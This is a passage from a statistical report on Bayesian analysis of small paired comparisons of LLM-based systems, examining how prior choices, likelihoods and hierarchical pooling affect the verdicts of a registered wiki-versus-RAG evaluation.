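$$p(\sigma\mid d)\;\propto\; e^{-\sigma^2/32}\;\times\;\sigma^{-(n-1)}e^{-S/(2\sigma^2)}\;\times\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{16+\sigma^2/n}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\bar d^{\,2}}{2(16+\sigma^2/n)}\right).$$

Here $S$, the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean, is 2 for these differences. The factor $e^{-\sigma^2/32}$ is the half-normal prior. The terms containing $S$ measure how well $\sigma$ matches the observed scatter, and the remaining terms measure how well $\sigma$ accounts for the distance of the sample mean $\bar d$ from zero.

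For groundedness, the median of $\sigma$ is about 1.5, with roughly a one in three chance that $\sigma$ exceeds 2 and a 15% chance that it exceeds 3. Averaging the conditional means over this distribution of $\sigma$ gives a posterior mean of +1.83. Cochran published +1.808, which has a little sampling error because it comes from random draws. Fixing $\sigma$ at the sample value of 1 would have shrunk the estimate by 2%, while allowing for larger values shrinks it by 8%.

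Averaging over $\sigma$ also gives the posterior wide tails. The 95% credible interval for $\mu$ runs from about −0.8 to 4.1, whereas it would run from 0.84 to 3.08 if $\sigma$ were fixed at 1. The posterior mixes narrow normal distributions from small values of $\sigma$ with broad ones from large values, and the broad ones produce the tails. About nine-tenths of the probability that $\mu$ is below zero comes from values of $\sigma$ above 2.

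If both priors were flat, the same averaging would produce a t distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. At $n = 3$ that is the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The posterior for groundedness has a mean only because the priors on $\mu$ and $\sigma$ make the tails lighter.

### The six published results

Cochran fitted the model separately to each criterion, once with the primary judge's marks and once with the average of the two judges' marks. The recomputed means come from numerical integration.

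| Criterion | Marks used | Sample mean | Published posterior mean | Recomputed | Threshold | Published probability of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure (n = 4) | Primary judge | +2.000 | +1.819 | +1.85 | +2 | 0.440 |
| Structure (n = 4) | Judge average | +1.625 | +1.500 | +1.52 | +2 | 0.283 |
| Cross-paper mapping (n = 4) | Primary judge | +6.250 | +5.060 | +5.07 | +2 | 0.938 |
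| Cross-paper mapping (n = 4) | Judge average | +6.625 | +5.589 | +5.58 | +2 | 0.967 |
| Groundedness (n = 3) | Primary judge | +2.000 | +1.808 | +1.83 | 0 | 0.937 |
| Groundedness (n = 3) | Judge average | +0.667 | +0.522 | +0.57 | 0 | 0.660 |

Integration also reproduces the published probabilities to within about 0.02. With either set of probabilities, cross-paper mapping on the averaged marks passes the 0.95 threshold, and it is the only result that Cochran counts as strongly corroborated. Mapping and groundedness on the primary judge's marks fall just short of the threshold.

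The estimate for Mapping shrinks by more than a point because its differences are widely scattered and their mean, +6.25, is large. A mean that large is unlikely under a prior centred on zero, and the posterior accounts for it partly by giving more weight to larger values of $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is larger, a high average from four questions is more likely to be due to chance, so the estimate shrinks more.

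On the primary judge's marks, the sample mean for structure is exactly at its threshold of +2. The posterior probability that $\mu$ reaches the threshold is 0.440, below one half, because shrinkage moves the centre of the posterior below 2. A prior centred on zero has this effect whenever the sample mean equals a positive threshold.

### What a posterior probability means

The 0.967 for mapping is the probability that the wiki's true mean advantage on questions like these is at least 2 points, given the priors, the normal likelihood and the four averaged differences. The probability that the wiki will win by at least 2 points on the next question is different, because it also depends on how much questions vary.

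The prior chance of reaching +2 was 31%. The averaged mapping marks raised this to 97%, but the averaged structure marks lowered it slightly, to 28%. For groundedness, the prior probability was 50%, and the averaged marks raised it only to 66%, or odds of about two to one.

The synthesis prediction requires both structure and mapping to reach +2. Cochran's model treats the criteria separately, so it gives no joint probability, but the chance that both reach +2 can't exceed the chance for either one alone. On the averaged marks, the joint probability is therefore at most 0.283, however strong the mapping result is.

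A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, assuming a particular value for the true difference, such as zero. For the primary judge's groundedness marks, a one-sided t test against zero gives p = 0.037. If the true mean were zero and the differences were normal, a t statistic at least this high would occur 3.7% of the time. This does not mean there is a 3.7% chance that RAG is worse.

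The two measures can also lead to different decisions. The groundedness result is significant in a one-sided t test at the 5% level, but its posterior probability of 0.937 is below 0.95. The same happens with the primary judge's mapping marks, where a test against +2 gives p = 0.036 and the posterior probability is 0.938. The two approaches would agree exactly if the prior on $\mu$ were flat and the prior on $\sigma$ were proportional to $1/\sigma$, which favours small spreads. Cochran's half-normal prior gives more weight to large spreads, and the prior on $\mu$ pulls the estimate towards zero.

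A posterior probability is guaranteed to match the actual coverage rate, on average, only if the true values follow the priors. The same holds for the Bayesian intervals that Bowyer and colleagues tested. Nobody has shown that the true values in comparisons of language-model systems follow these priors.

The probabilities also describe judged scores rather than quality itself. On groundedness, the two judges' marks for the 26 answers had a rank correlation of only 0.04, compared with 0.81 on mapping. The model uses one averaged difference per question and has no term for disagreement between judges. If the judges give differences of equal size in opposite directions, the average is zero, and the model treats it as just as precise as if both judges had found no difference.

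### Are judged differences normal?

The t interval and the Bayesian model both assume that the differences are normally distributed. *Bayesian approach to the Student's t-test based on the B-FBST* (2026) notes that the t test depends on this assumption most when samples are small, which is also when it is hardest to check. Arawjo prefers methods that don't assume normality because scores from language-model evaluations are rarely normal. Paired differences are somewhat less skewed than the scores themselves. If two systems are interchangeable, their differences are symmetric around zero even when the scores are heavily skewed.

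The scale's maximum of 10 limits how far the wiki can outscore RAG on cross-paper mapping. The second judge gave the wiki a 10 for mapping on all 13 questions, so each of that judge's differences is 10 minus RAG's mark. If RAG gets a 7, the wiki can win by at most 3 points, however much better its answer is. The differences may therefore understate the wiki's advantage.

The normal model also has no limits, whereas the differences cannot exceed +9. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the primary judge's mapping differences would put 19% of differences above +9. This affects the estimate of the mean less, because only about 1% of the posterior for $\mu$ lies above +9. Removing those impossible values would barely change the probability that $\mu$ is at least +2.

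Whole-number marks can cause a more serious failure. The primary judge gave both systems a 9 for conflict awareness on each of the three factual questions, so all three differences are 0. With no scatter, $S = 0$, and the weight on small values of $\sigma$ grows like $1/\sigma^2$ as $\sigma$ approaches zero. The total weight is therefore infinite, and the model has no valid posterior. None of Cochran's predictions used that criterion on those questions, so the problem does not affect the six published results. But identical differences are quite likely with three questions and a coarse scale. A likelihood that allowed for rounding would avoid the problem, because a recorded difference of 0 would cover a range of underlying differences.

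### A Student-t likelihood

A single unusual question can strongly affect a normal model. On the averaged marks, three of the four structure differences are between +0.5 and +1.5, and the fourth is +3.5.

In 2013 the psychologist John Kruschke proposed replacing the t test with BEST (Bayesian Estimation Supersedes the T-test), a Bayesian model that handles outliers better. The statistics blog Publishable Stuff (2014) explains that the ordinary t test uses a t distribution for the standardised sample mean, whereas Kruschke's model uses one for the data themselves. The t distribution has heavier tails than a normal distribution, which makes extreme observations more probable under the model and reduces their influence on the estimated centre and spread.

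The t distribution has an extra parameter, $\nu$, that controls how heavy its tails are. At $\nu = 1$ the distribution is the Cauchy, and as $\nu$ grows it approaches the normal. Kruschke calls $\nu$ the "normality parameter" in *Prior on df (normality) parameter in t distribution* (2015).

Four differences contain almost no information about $\nu$. The averaged structure differences are only 1.2 times as likely under the best-fitting normal distribution as under the best-fitting Cauchy, and the ratio is 2.1 for the primary judge's mapping differences. But the choice of distribution affects the estimates. For structure, the best-fitting normal is centred on 1.6 and the Cauchy on about 1.1. For mapping, the centres are 6.25 and about 7.6. Heavy tails would weaken the case for a 2-point advantage on structure and raise the estimate for mapping.

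Discounting an extreme difference can also be a mistake. Robust methods work well when outliers are errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, but the +3.5 on structure comes from a question on which both judges thought the wiki's answer was much better organised. If one question in four produces such a gap, the gap should count towards the mean, which is what Cochran's prediction is about.

A reader of Kruschke's post *Better than the t test* (2011) asked whether the method needs a minimum sample size, perhaps five per group. Kruschke replied that it does not, because very small samples produce very broad posteriors. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but at n = 3 the priors largely determine how broad the posterior is.

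### Ordinal models

The normal and Student-t models both treat a rise from 1 to 3 as equal to a rise from 7 to 9, although Cochran's rubric describes only what earns a 1, a 5 and a 10. Ordinal models assume only that higher marks are better.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe such a model for marks from 1 to 10. Each answer has a position $\phi$ on an unobserved continuous scale, which nine cutpoints $c_1 < \dots < c_9$ divide into ten bands. The probability of a mark of $j$ or lower follows from

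$$\log\frac{P(\text{mark}\le j)}{P(\text{mark}> j)} = c_j-\phi.$$

The bands need not be equally wide. If a judge gives a 10 to anything reasonably good, the top band is wide, and the model can represent this ceiling by letting responses that score 10 differ in quality. The model also never predicts a mark outside the scale. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the same structure to study judges, with a parameter for the noise in each judge's assessments of quality.

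The case for these models is that averages of ordinal marks can mislead. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, by Liddell and Kruschke, shows that treating ordinal marks as equally spaced numbers can create false effects, hide real ones and even reverse the order of two groups. They warn that an analyst who treats marks this way has no sure way to detect these errors, and they recommend ordinal models. Other statisticians defend means and t tests for rating scales, citing decades of studies in which these methods gave accurate results even when their assumptions were violated. Both views can be right, because the error depends on how the marks are distributed. Reversals become a concern when one system's marks bunch at the end of the scale and the other's do not, as happens with mapping.

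*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) combines ordinal marks with pairwise preferences and adds terms for the judge's biases. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, a judge's preference for longer answers persisted after the analysis allowed for the models' abilities. One standard deviation of extra relative length raised the odds of winning by about 18%. The wiki's longer answers may have benefited in the same way, regardless of the likelihood chosen for the paired differences.

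Cochran's samples are far too small for these richer models. Each judge gives eight marks on each criterion with four questions, and six with three, but the model must estimate nine cutpoints as well as any differences between systems or questions. Dubois and colleagues illustrate their method with 100 simulated responses. A Bayesian can still fit an ordinal model to eight marks, but the priors on the cutpoints would determine most of the scale. The tutorial *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology* also describes three main classes of ordinal model, and eight marks could hardly distinguish between them.

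An ordinal model's estimates would be on the unobserved scale, whose units are arbitrary, while Cochran's threshold is 2 points on the rubric. To test the registered prediction, an analyst would have to convert the estimates back into expected marks. The model would also need each judge's marks separately, because an average of 7.5 is not one of the ten categories.

### Priors without pooling

The model has priors on both its mean and its standard deviation, but it isn't hierarchical because the centre of 0 and the scales of 4 are fixed. A hierarchical model estimates the centre or spread of a distribution shared by several groups, so each group's data affect the estimates for the others. This model shrinks every estimate towards zero rather than towards an average of other results, and the data for one criterion don't affect the estimates for another.

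The six rows of results therefore come from separate fits, but they are not independent evidence, because the averaged marks include the primary judge's. Cochran's model fits each cell using only the questions in that cell. The primary judge also marked structure on nine other questions, where the wiki led by 2.1 points on average and the differences had a standard deviation of 1.4, almost the same as on the four synthesis questions. Those nine differences could help to estimate $\sigma$ if the spread is similar across question types.

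## How far the prior decides the answer

To see how much of a posterior probability comes from the prior, an analyst can change the prior and keep the data and the likelihood fixed. The usual prior for comparison is the reference prior, which is flat in $\mu$ and in $\log\sigma$. It treats every mean difference as equally plausible, and it gives a spread between 1 and 2 the same weight as one between 2 and 4. Its total weight is infinite, so statisticians call it improper, but it gives a valid posterior whenever at least two of the observed differences are unequal. Averaging over $\sigma$ leaves

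$$p(\mu\mid d)\;\propto\;\left[S+n(\mu-\bar d)^2\right]^{-n/2}.$$

The posterior for $\mu$ is a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, centred on the sample mean $\bar d$ and scaled by the standard error $s/\sqrt n$. The probability that $\mu$ is at least $\theta$ is therefore the area of a standard t distribution below $t=(\bar d-\theta)/(s/\sqrt n)$.

For the primary judge's groundedness marks, the mean is 2, the threshold is 0 and the standard error is $1/\sqrt3$, so $t=2\sqrt3\approx3.46$. With two degrees of freedom the area has a simple formula:

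$$\frac12+\frac{t}{2\sqrt{t^2+2}}=\frac12\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{12}{14}}\right)=0.963.$$

The registered priors gave 0.937. The table repeats the calculation for all six results and adds another prior meant to express ignorance, which is flat in $\sigma$ instead of $\log\sigma$.

| Criterion | Marks used | Registered priors (published) | Flat in μ and log σ | Flat in μ and σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Primary judge | 0.440 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
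| Structure | Judge average | 0.283 | 0.304 | 0.344 |
| Cross-paper mapping | Primary judge | 0.938 | 0.964 | 0.923 |
| Cross-paper mapping | Judge average | 0.967 | 0.982 | 0.951 |
| Groundedness | Primary judge | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.877 |
| Groundedness | Judge average | 0.660 | 0.698 | 0.630 |

On the primary judge's marks, switching to the reference prior moves both mapping and groundedness from just below the 0.95 threshold to just above it, so the choice of prior alone decides whether both or neither count as "strongly corroborated". The averaged marks, on which Cochran bases the verdicts, are less sensitive to the prior. Mapping passes under all three priors, and the other two results are far below the threshold.

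The two flat priors also give different results, 0.963 and 0.877 for groundedness on the primary judge's marks. This gap is more than three times as large as the one between the reference prior and the registered priors. An analyst can't avoid the choice by asking for a prior with no information, because a prior that is flat on one scale is not flat on the other.

### Why the prior on the spread matters so much

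A few differences give a very imprecise estimate of $\sigma$. The groundedness differences have a sample standard deviation of 1, and the usual 95% confidence interval for $\sigma$, which assumes normal data, runs from 0.52 to 6.3. As a multiple of the sample standard deviation, the interval runs from 0.57 to 3.7 with four questions and from 0.80 to 1.34 with 30. With two questions, the upper end is 32 times the sample standard deviation.

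Large spreads are especially hard to rule out. With a flat prior on $\mu$, the likelihood falls off as $1/\sigma^{\,n-1}$ once $\sigma$ is well above the observed scatter. Doubling a large $\sigma$ then divides the likelihood by 2 when n = 2, by 4 when n = 3, by 16 when n = 5 and by more than 500 million when n = 30. So with two to five questions, the prior mostly determines how large $\sigma$ can plausibly be, and the width of the posterior for $\mu$ depends on that limit.

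For groundedness, most of the change in probability comes from the prior on the spread, $\sigma$. Replacing the reference prior on $\sigma$ with the registered half-normal, while keeping the prior on $\mu$ flat, lowers the probability from 0.963 to 0.947. Adding the registered prior on $\mu$ lowers it only to 0.943 (computed by numerical integration).

The results differ for Mapping on the primary judge's marks. The half-normal prior raises the probability from 0.964 to 0.978, because these differences are widely scattered and the prior gives very little weight to the largest spreads. The prior on $\mu$ then lowers the probability to 0.938 by strongly shrinking the sample mean, which is large.

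### Tails and behaviour near zero

In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) compared several priors for the standard deviation of true coaching effects across eight schools that had run coaching programmes for the SAT, a US college admissions test. This standard deviation could not realistically exceed 100 points. A uniform prior on it worked well with data from all eight schools, and most of the posterior lay below 20 points.

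Gelman then kept only the first three schools. The same uniform prior gave a posterior with a very long right tail that included unreasonably high values. A half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 25 removed much of that tail without distorting the range the data supported. The half-Cauchy, the positive half of a Cauchy distribution, belongs to the half-t family, whose light-tailed limit is the half-normal. Gelman recommended starting with a uniform prior unless there are fewer than about five groups, and using a prior from the half-t family when very large values need to be restricted. With one or two groups, the uniform prior gives no valid posterior.

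Many Bayesians had preferred an inverse-gamma prior on the variance, which keeps the algebra simple. Gelman advised against the supposedly uninformative versions, whose two parameters are equal and small. In the schools example, the data are consistent with a between-school standard deviation of zero, because sampling error alone could explain the differences in the schools' results. An inverse-gamma prior with both parameters at 0.001 has a sharp peak near zero, and the posterior kept that peak.

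This problem mostly disappears in Cochran's model, which has no separate sampling error for each question, so $\sigma$ cannot be zero if two differences are unequal. Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction between the two kinds of model in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*. With both parameters set to 0.001, the inverse-gamma prior is almost the same as the reference prior and would give about 0.963 for groundedness.

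An inverse-gamma prior on the variance with both parameters at 1 has the same effect as two extra degrees of freedom with a variance of 1. Three differences supply only two degrees of freedom, so half of the information about the spread would come from the prior. With a flat prior on $\mu$, this prior raises the groundedness probability to 0.987.

Later work also favoured half-t priors, though not unanimously. Polson and Scott, in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, argued that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default when a model needs a proper prior. In simulations reported in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors usually gave less biased estimates of the standard deviation, but inverse-gamma priors generally gave similar coverage with shorter intervals. A post on Gelman's blog, *How about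 zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), describes a move from half-Cauchy priors to half-normal priors with a scale of 1.

Priors with the same median can have very different tails. The table uses the comparison by Röver and colleagues, with each prior rescaled to a median of 2.7, the median of Cochran's half-normal prior. Differences between marks on a scale from 1 to 10 cannot have a standard deviation above 9, so the last column gives each prior's probability of an impossible standard deviation.

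| Prior on σ, with median 2.7 | 95% of the prior lies below | Probability that σ exceeds 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal | 7.8 | 2% |
| Half-t, 4 degrees of freedom | 10.1 | 7% |
| Exponential | 11.7 | 10% |
| Half-Cauchy | 34 | 19% |

A prior with a heavier tail does not always weaken a result. Replacing the registered half-normal with the half-Cauchy in the table barely changes the probability for averaged mapping, from 0.964 to 0.961, but raises the probability for groundedness on the primary judge's marks from 0.943 to 0.955, above the 0.95 cut-off. At equal medians, the half-Cauchy is also about 18% denser near zero, and three differences close together favour small spreads. Röver and colleagues consider small differences between similar priors unimportant in practice, and this change of 0.012 is small and matters only because the cut-off is fixed.

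### Evidence from meta-analyses of two to five studies

Medical statisticians have tested half-normal priors on very small samples, because a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies, often has only a few. Seide, Röver and Friede (2018), in *Likelihood-based random-effects meta-analysis with few studies*, collected 40 meta-analyses from a German health institute, 21 of which included only two studies. The unknown spread here is the heterogeneity, the standard deviation of the true treatment effect between studies.

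Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases*, simulated 10,000 meta-analyses of three studies each, modelled on a review of transplant drugs for children. They measured effects as log odds ratios and set the true heterogeneity to 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is substantial and 1 is large.

| Method for a 95% interval | Coverage | Mean width |
|---|---|---|
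| Normal multiplier, estimated heterogeneity | 91.7% | 2.51 |
| Knapp-Hartung method, based on the t distribution | 99.9% | 5.58 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior from 0 to 4 | 100.0% | 4.84 |
| Bayesian, half-normal prior with scale 1 | 98.0% | 3.00 |
| Bayesian, half-normal prior with scale 0.5 | 94.2% | 2.38 |

The half-normal with scale 0.5 came closest to 95% coverage and gave the shortest intervals. The choice of prior had a large effect, since the uniform prior made the intervals twice as wide. In a matching simulation with six studies and a true heterogeneity of 0.5, the uniform prior made them only about 1.5 times as wide. In more general simulations with three, five and ten studies, the Bayesian intervals also tended to be shorter than the Knapp-Hartung ones.

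Combining only two studies is harder still, because a t interval then has one degree of freedom and a multiplier of 12.7. *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (Friede, Röver and colleagues, 2016) describes two transplant trials that each found a statistically significant effect, yet the t-based interval for their combined odds ratio ran from about 0 to 129. Methods that estimate the heterogeneity and then treat the estimate as exact can instead give intervals that are too narrow. In simulations of two trials with 25 patients each and a true heterogeneity of 0.5, the estimate was zero 47% of the time.

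The Bayesian intervals for two studies had good coverage when the true heterogeneity was likely under the prior. With a half-normal prior of scale 0.5, coverage was reasonable up to a heterogeneity of 0.5 and dropped considerably above that. Seide and colleagues found a similar pattern with up to ten studies. The Bayesian intervals had better coverage than normal-multiplier intervals except in some cases of very large heterogeneity.

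These results support half-normal priors in general, but they don't validate a scale of 4 for judged differences. Each study in a meta-analysis has its own standard error, based on many patients, while a single paired difference has none. Medical statisticians can also check their scales against hundreds of earlier meta-analyses. Evaluators would need a similar collection of question-level differences to know which spreads are typical on a 10-point rubric.

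### Choosing and testing a prior

Without such a collection, the scale is a good place to start. Differences can range from −9 to +9, and if they were spread evenly over those 18 points, their standard deviation would be 5.2. Röver and colleagues warn that a normal distribution on a bounded scale extends well beyond it once the standard deviation exceeds a quarter of the range, which is 4.5 here. The registered prior gives a 26% chance that $\sigma$ is above 4.5.

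A prior predictive simulation tests both priors together. Before looking at any real marks, the analyst draws a value of $\mu$ and a value of $\sigma$ from their priors, draws three or four differences from the resulting normal distribution, and repeats this thousands of times. The priors are too wide if many simulated differences would be impossible or absurd on the rubric, and too narrow if the simulations rarely produce a difference that an experienced evaluator would expect to see occasionally.

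The table shows the results of refitting the model with different scales for the half-normal prior, while keeping the registered prior on $\mu$. The probabilities come from numerical integration, so those for a scale of 4 differ slightly from the published ones.

| Scale of half-normal prior on σ | Simulated differences beyond ±9 | Mapping, judge average | Mapping, primary judge | Groundedness, primary judge |
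|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.972 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.964 | 0.938 | 0.943 |
| 8 | 23% | 0.923 | 0.885 | 0.919 |

With a prior scale of 2, all three results pass the 0.95 threshold. With 4, only averaged mapping passes, and with 8, none do. Averaged mapping falls below the threshold once the scale is a little above 5. The predictive simulation is evidence against 8, since nearly a quarter of the differences that scale implies could not occur, but it gives no reason to prefer 4 to 2 or 5.

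The prior on $\mu$ needs the same test. Raising its standard deviation from 4 to 8 gives a probability of 0.984 for averaged mapping, while lowering it to 2 gives only 0.75. If the 4 in the registered N(0, 4) had been read as a variance, the standard deviation would have been 2, and the only strongly corroborated result would no longer have been strongly corroborated.

Kallioinen and colleagues developed a more systematic check called power-scaling. The analyst raises the prior density to a power $\alpha$, so that values below 1 weaken the prior and values above 1 strengthen it, and sees how far the posterior moves. Software can usually do this by reweighting the existing posterior draws instead of fitting the model again. For normal and half-normal priors centred on zero, the operation simply changes the scale from 4 to $4/\sqrt\alpha$. The probabilities for averaged mapping become:

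| Power α | Both priors scaled | Only the prior on μ | Only the prior on σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (weaker) | 0.966 | 0.979 | 0.943 |
| 1 (registered) | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| 2 (stronger) | 0.952 | 0.914 | 0.981 |

The probability stays above 0.95 when the analyst scales both priors together, but this stability is partly a coincidence. A stronger prior on $\mu$ pulls the mean towards zero and lowers the probability, while a stronger prior on $\sigma$ rules out large spreads and raises it. The two effects largely cancel, so scaling the priors only together would hide how much each one matters.

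### Asking a language model for the prior

An evaluator without past data might ask a language model for a prior. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested this for regressions with few observations. They described each problem to Claude Opus 4.7 or the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and asked for a prior mean and standard deviation for every coefficient. They compared the resulting predictions with those from the best conventional prior centred on zero.

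With 20 observations, the elicited means clearly helped on one of four main benchmarks, a set of New York house sales from May and June 2026, where they cut prediction error by 5.8%. They helped marginally on two and increased the average error on the fourth. Zou and Liu also used fixed rules to choose 18 more problems. The elicited means reduced error by 1.7% to 7.4% on six of these, increased it by 8.8% to 57% on four, and changed it little on the other eight. Two of the four problems where error increased used synthetic data whose descriptions did not match how the data were generated.

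The models' 95% intervals were unreliable, containing anywhere from 10% to 100% of the true coefficients depending on the problem. An average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer, because the errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, paraphrased prompts and the two vendors. An analyst who treated the 20 answers as independent estimates would be far too confident.

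It was safer to take only the mean from the language model and estimate the prior's width from the data. In a test with randomly chosen coefficients, this cut the harm from a wrong mean to about a quarter of what it was with the model's own width. But the method needs more data than Cochran's comparison has. The regressions had at least 20 observations and several coefficients, enough to estimate how far off the elicited means tended to be. Cochran's comparison has a single $\mu$ and three or four questions, so it provides only one sample mean for estimating the width.

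### The dispute over informative priors

One argument for informative priors is that three observations cannot support a useful conclusion without outside knowledge, so an analyst should state that knowledge openly. Röver and colleagues describe the prior as one more assumption, alongside a normal likelihood and independent observations. Omitting an informative prior can also mean ignoring known facts. Under the reference prior, 8% of the posterior probability for averaged mapping falls on mean differences above +9, which the rubric makes impossible.

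Critics object that an informative prior can build in the conclusion. Someone who reads that the wiki's advantage has a 97% chance of reaching 2 points may assume that the figure comes from the four questions alone, when a different but defensible prior scale would have given 92% or 99%. The choice of centre raises the same problem. Cochran expected the wiki to win on the synthesis questions, and a prior centred on 0 leaves that expectation out. If the prior were centred on +2 to include it, a critic could fairly say that the prediction was being used as evidence for itself. The prior chance of reaching the threshold would rise from 31% to 50%, and the posterior probability for structure on the primary judge's marks would rise from 0.44 to exactly 0.50, with the same four differences.

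Defenders can reply that the alternatives also depend on assumptions, as the two flat priors show, and that an explicit prior at least lets readers substitute their own. Röver and colleagues accept that analysts with different priors may draw different conclusions from the same data. This reply is persuasive if the report includes the question-level differences and results under several priors, but much weaker if it gives only one probability and whether it passed 0.95.

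Three of the six verdicts change when the prior's half-normal scale moves between 2 and 8, so an analyst who could choose the scale after seeing the marks could largely choose the verdicts. Cochran prevented this by registering a scale of 4 before any judge had marked an answer. But registration is not evidence that 4 was a good choice, and it does not make the results less sensitive to the scale.

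Fixing the prior in a registered plan also conflicts with some standard Bayesian advice. Gelman treats a weakly informative prior as provisional. If the posterior makes no sense, the analyst evidently knows something that the prior left out, and should revise the prior to include it. Under a registered plan, the analyst can still do this, but has to report the revised analysis separately from the registered verdict.

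A plan can allow for the uncertainty by registering several priors and requiring a result to pass under all of them. If Cochran had registered half-normal scales of 2, 4 and 8 under this rule, none of the six results would have been strongly corroborated. With scales of 2, 4 and 5, averaged mapping would have passed, with a probability of 0.951 at a scale of 5.

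## Hierarchical models that share information across questions, tasks and judges

Registering several priors shows how much a result depends on the prior, but not which prior to use. When an evaluation covers several groups of questions, a hierarchical model can estimate the prior's centre and standard deviation from the results of all the groups together, rather than fixing them at 0 and 4 as Cochran did.

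### Two levels

Suppose the questions fall into groups, such as legal, medical and climate questions. Let $d_{ij}$ be the paired difference on question $i$ of group $j$, and $\mu_j$ the true mean difference for that group. The model is

$$d_{ij}\sim\mathcal N(\mu_j,\sigma^2),\qquad \mu_j\sim\mathcal N(m,\tau^2).$$

The first part describes questions within a group, as in Cochran's model. The second part treats the group means as draws from a common distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, the spread between groups. Both $m$ and $\tau$ have their own priors, which the data update.

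To see how the groups share information, suppose that $\sigma$, $m$ and $\tau$ are known. If group $j$ has $n_j$ questions and a sample mean of $\bar d_j$, the logarithm of the posterior for $\mu_j$ is, apart from a constant,

$$-\frac{n_j(\bar d_j-\mu_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{(\mu_j-m)^2}{2\tau^2}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero and solving for $\mu_j$ gives

$$\hat\mu_j=w_j\bar d_j+(1-w_j)\,m,\qquad w_j=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n_j}.$$

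The weight $w_j$ is the share of the estimate that comes from the group's own questions. With $m=0$ and $\tau=4$, it equals the shrinkage factor in Cochran's model. The hierarchical model estimates $m$ by averaging the group means with weights proportional to $1/(\tau^2+\sigma^2/n_j)$.

If $\tau=0$, all groups have the same true mean and every $w_j$ is 0, which is called complete pooling. As $\tau$ grows, every $w_j$ approaches 1 and each group is estimated almost entirely from its own data. The limit is called no pooling, and anything between the two extremes is partial pooling.

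### An invented example with three groups

Imagine 18 questions in three groups, with $\sigma=2$ and $\tau=1$. The estimate of $m$ is then 2.0.

| Group | Questions | No pooling | Weight on own data | Partial pooling | Complete pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 2 | 3.50 | 1/3 | 2.50 | 1.61 |
| Medical | 4 | 2.50 | 1/2 | 2.25 | 1.61 |
| Climate | 12 | 1.00 | 3/4 | 1.25 | 1.61 |

The legal estimate moves furthest because it is based on only two questions. It also gains the most precision, with its standard error falling from 1.41 to 0.97, while the climate group's barely changes, from 0.58 to 0.54. Complete pooling has the smallest standard error, 0.47, but climate questions dominate its estimate for the legal group.

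These gains assume that $\tau$ is known to be 1. In practice the analyst has to estimate it, and three group means provide little information about how much groups vary. The next table shows how probable the same data are under other values of $\tau$, relative to $\tau=1$, after averaging over $m$ with a flat prior.

| τ | Relative probability of the data | Estimate for the legal group |
|---|---|---|
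| 0 | 0.73 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 3.07 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3.37 |

The data hardly distinguish identical groups from groups that differ by several points, yet the legal estimate doubles between the top and bottom rows. Estimating $\tau$ from a few groups is difficult in the same way as estimating $\sigma$ from three questions, and the prior on $\tau$ matters for the same reason. Adding more climate questions would not help much, because estimating $\tau$ better requires more groups.

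### Nested and crossed data

Data are nested when each lower-level unit belongs to only one higher-level unit, as when each question belongs to one topic or each repeated run belongs to one question. Data are crossed when every unit of one kind is paired with every unit of another, as when several judges all mark the same answers.

In Cochran's data, systems, questions, judges and criteria are all crossed, and the questions are nested in six types. Repeated runs would be nested within each combination of system and question, but each system answered each question only once. We therefore can't tell how much of a difference comes from the question and how much from random variation in the system's answers.

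Running each question several times separates the variation between runs from the variation between questions. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the institute's study of statistical models for evaluations, compares two tasks on which a set of language models averaged about 83%: word problems about small tables, and judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered the same question more consistently on the table task than on the logic task, but their performance varied more between questions. More runs per question would therefore help more on the logic task, and more questions would help more on the table task.

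Crossed data allow a similar split between several sources of variation. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, using several prompts. They fitted a random-effects model to the squared gap between each rating and the pupils' learning gains, with terms for transcripts, rubric items, models, prompts and their interactions. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, so averaging over more models would have left most of the error in place.

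### Pooling in AI evaluations

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, a framework and software package for hierarchical Bayesian analysis from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. They intend it especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. It uses generalized linear models, which apply the same two-level idea to right-or-wrong answers by modelling the log odds of success.

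In their first demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated Claude's accuracy at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Averaging all the answers would give about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance instead lies midway between the accuracies for the two domains. This is a sensible way to weight the domains, but it does not show that the method helps with small samples, and an evaluator could get much the same figure by averaging the two accuracies.

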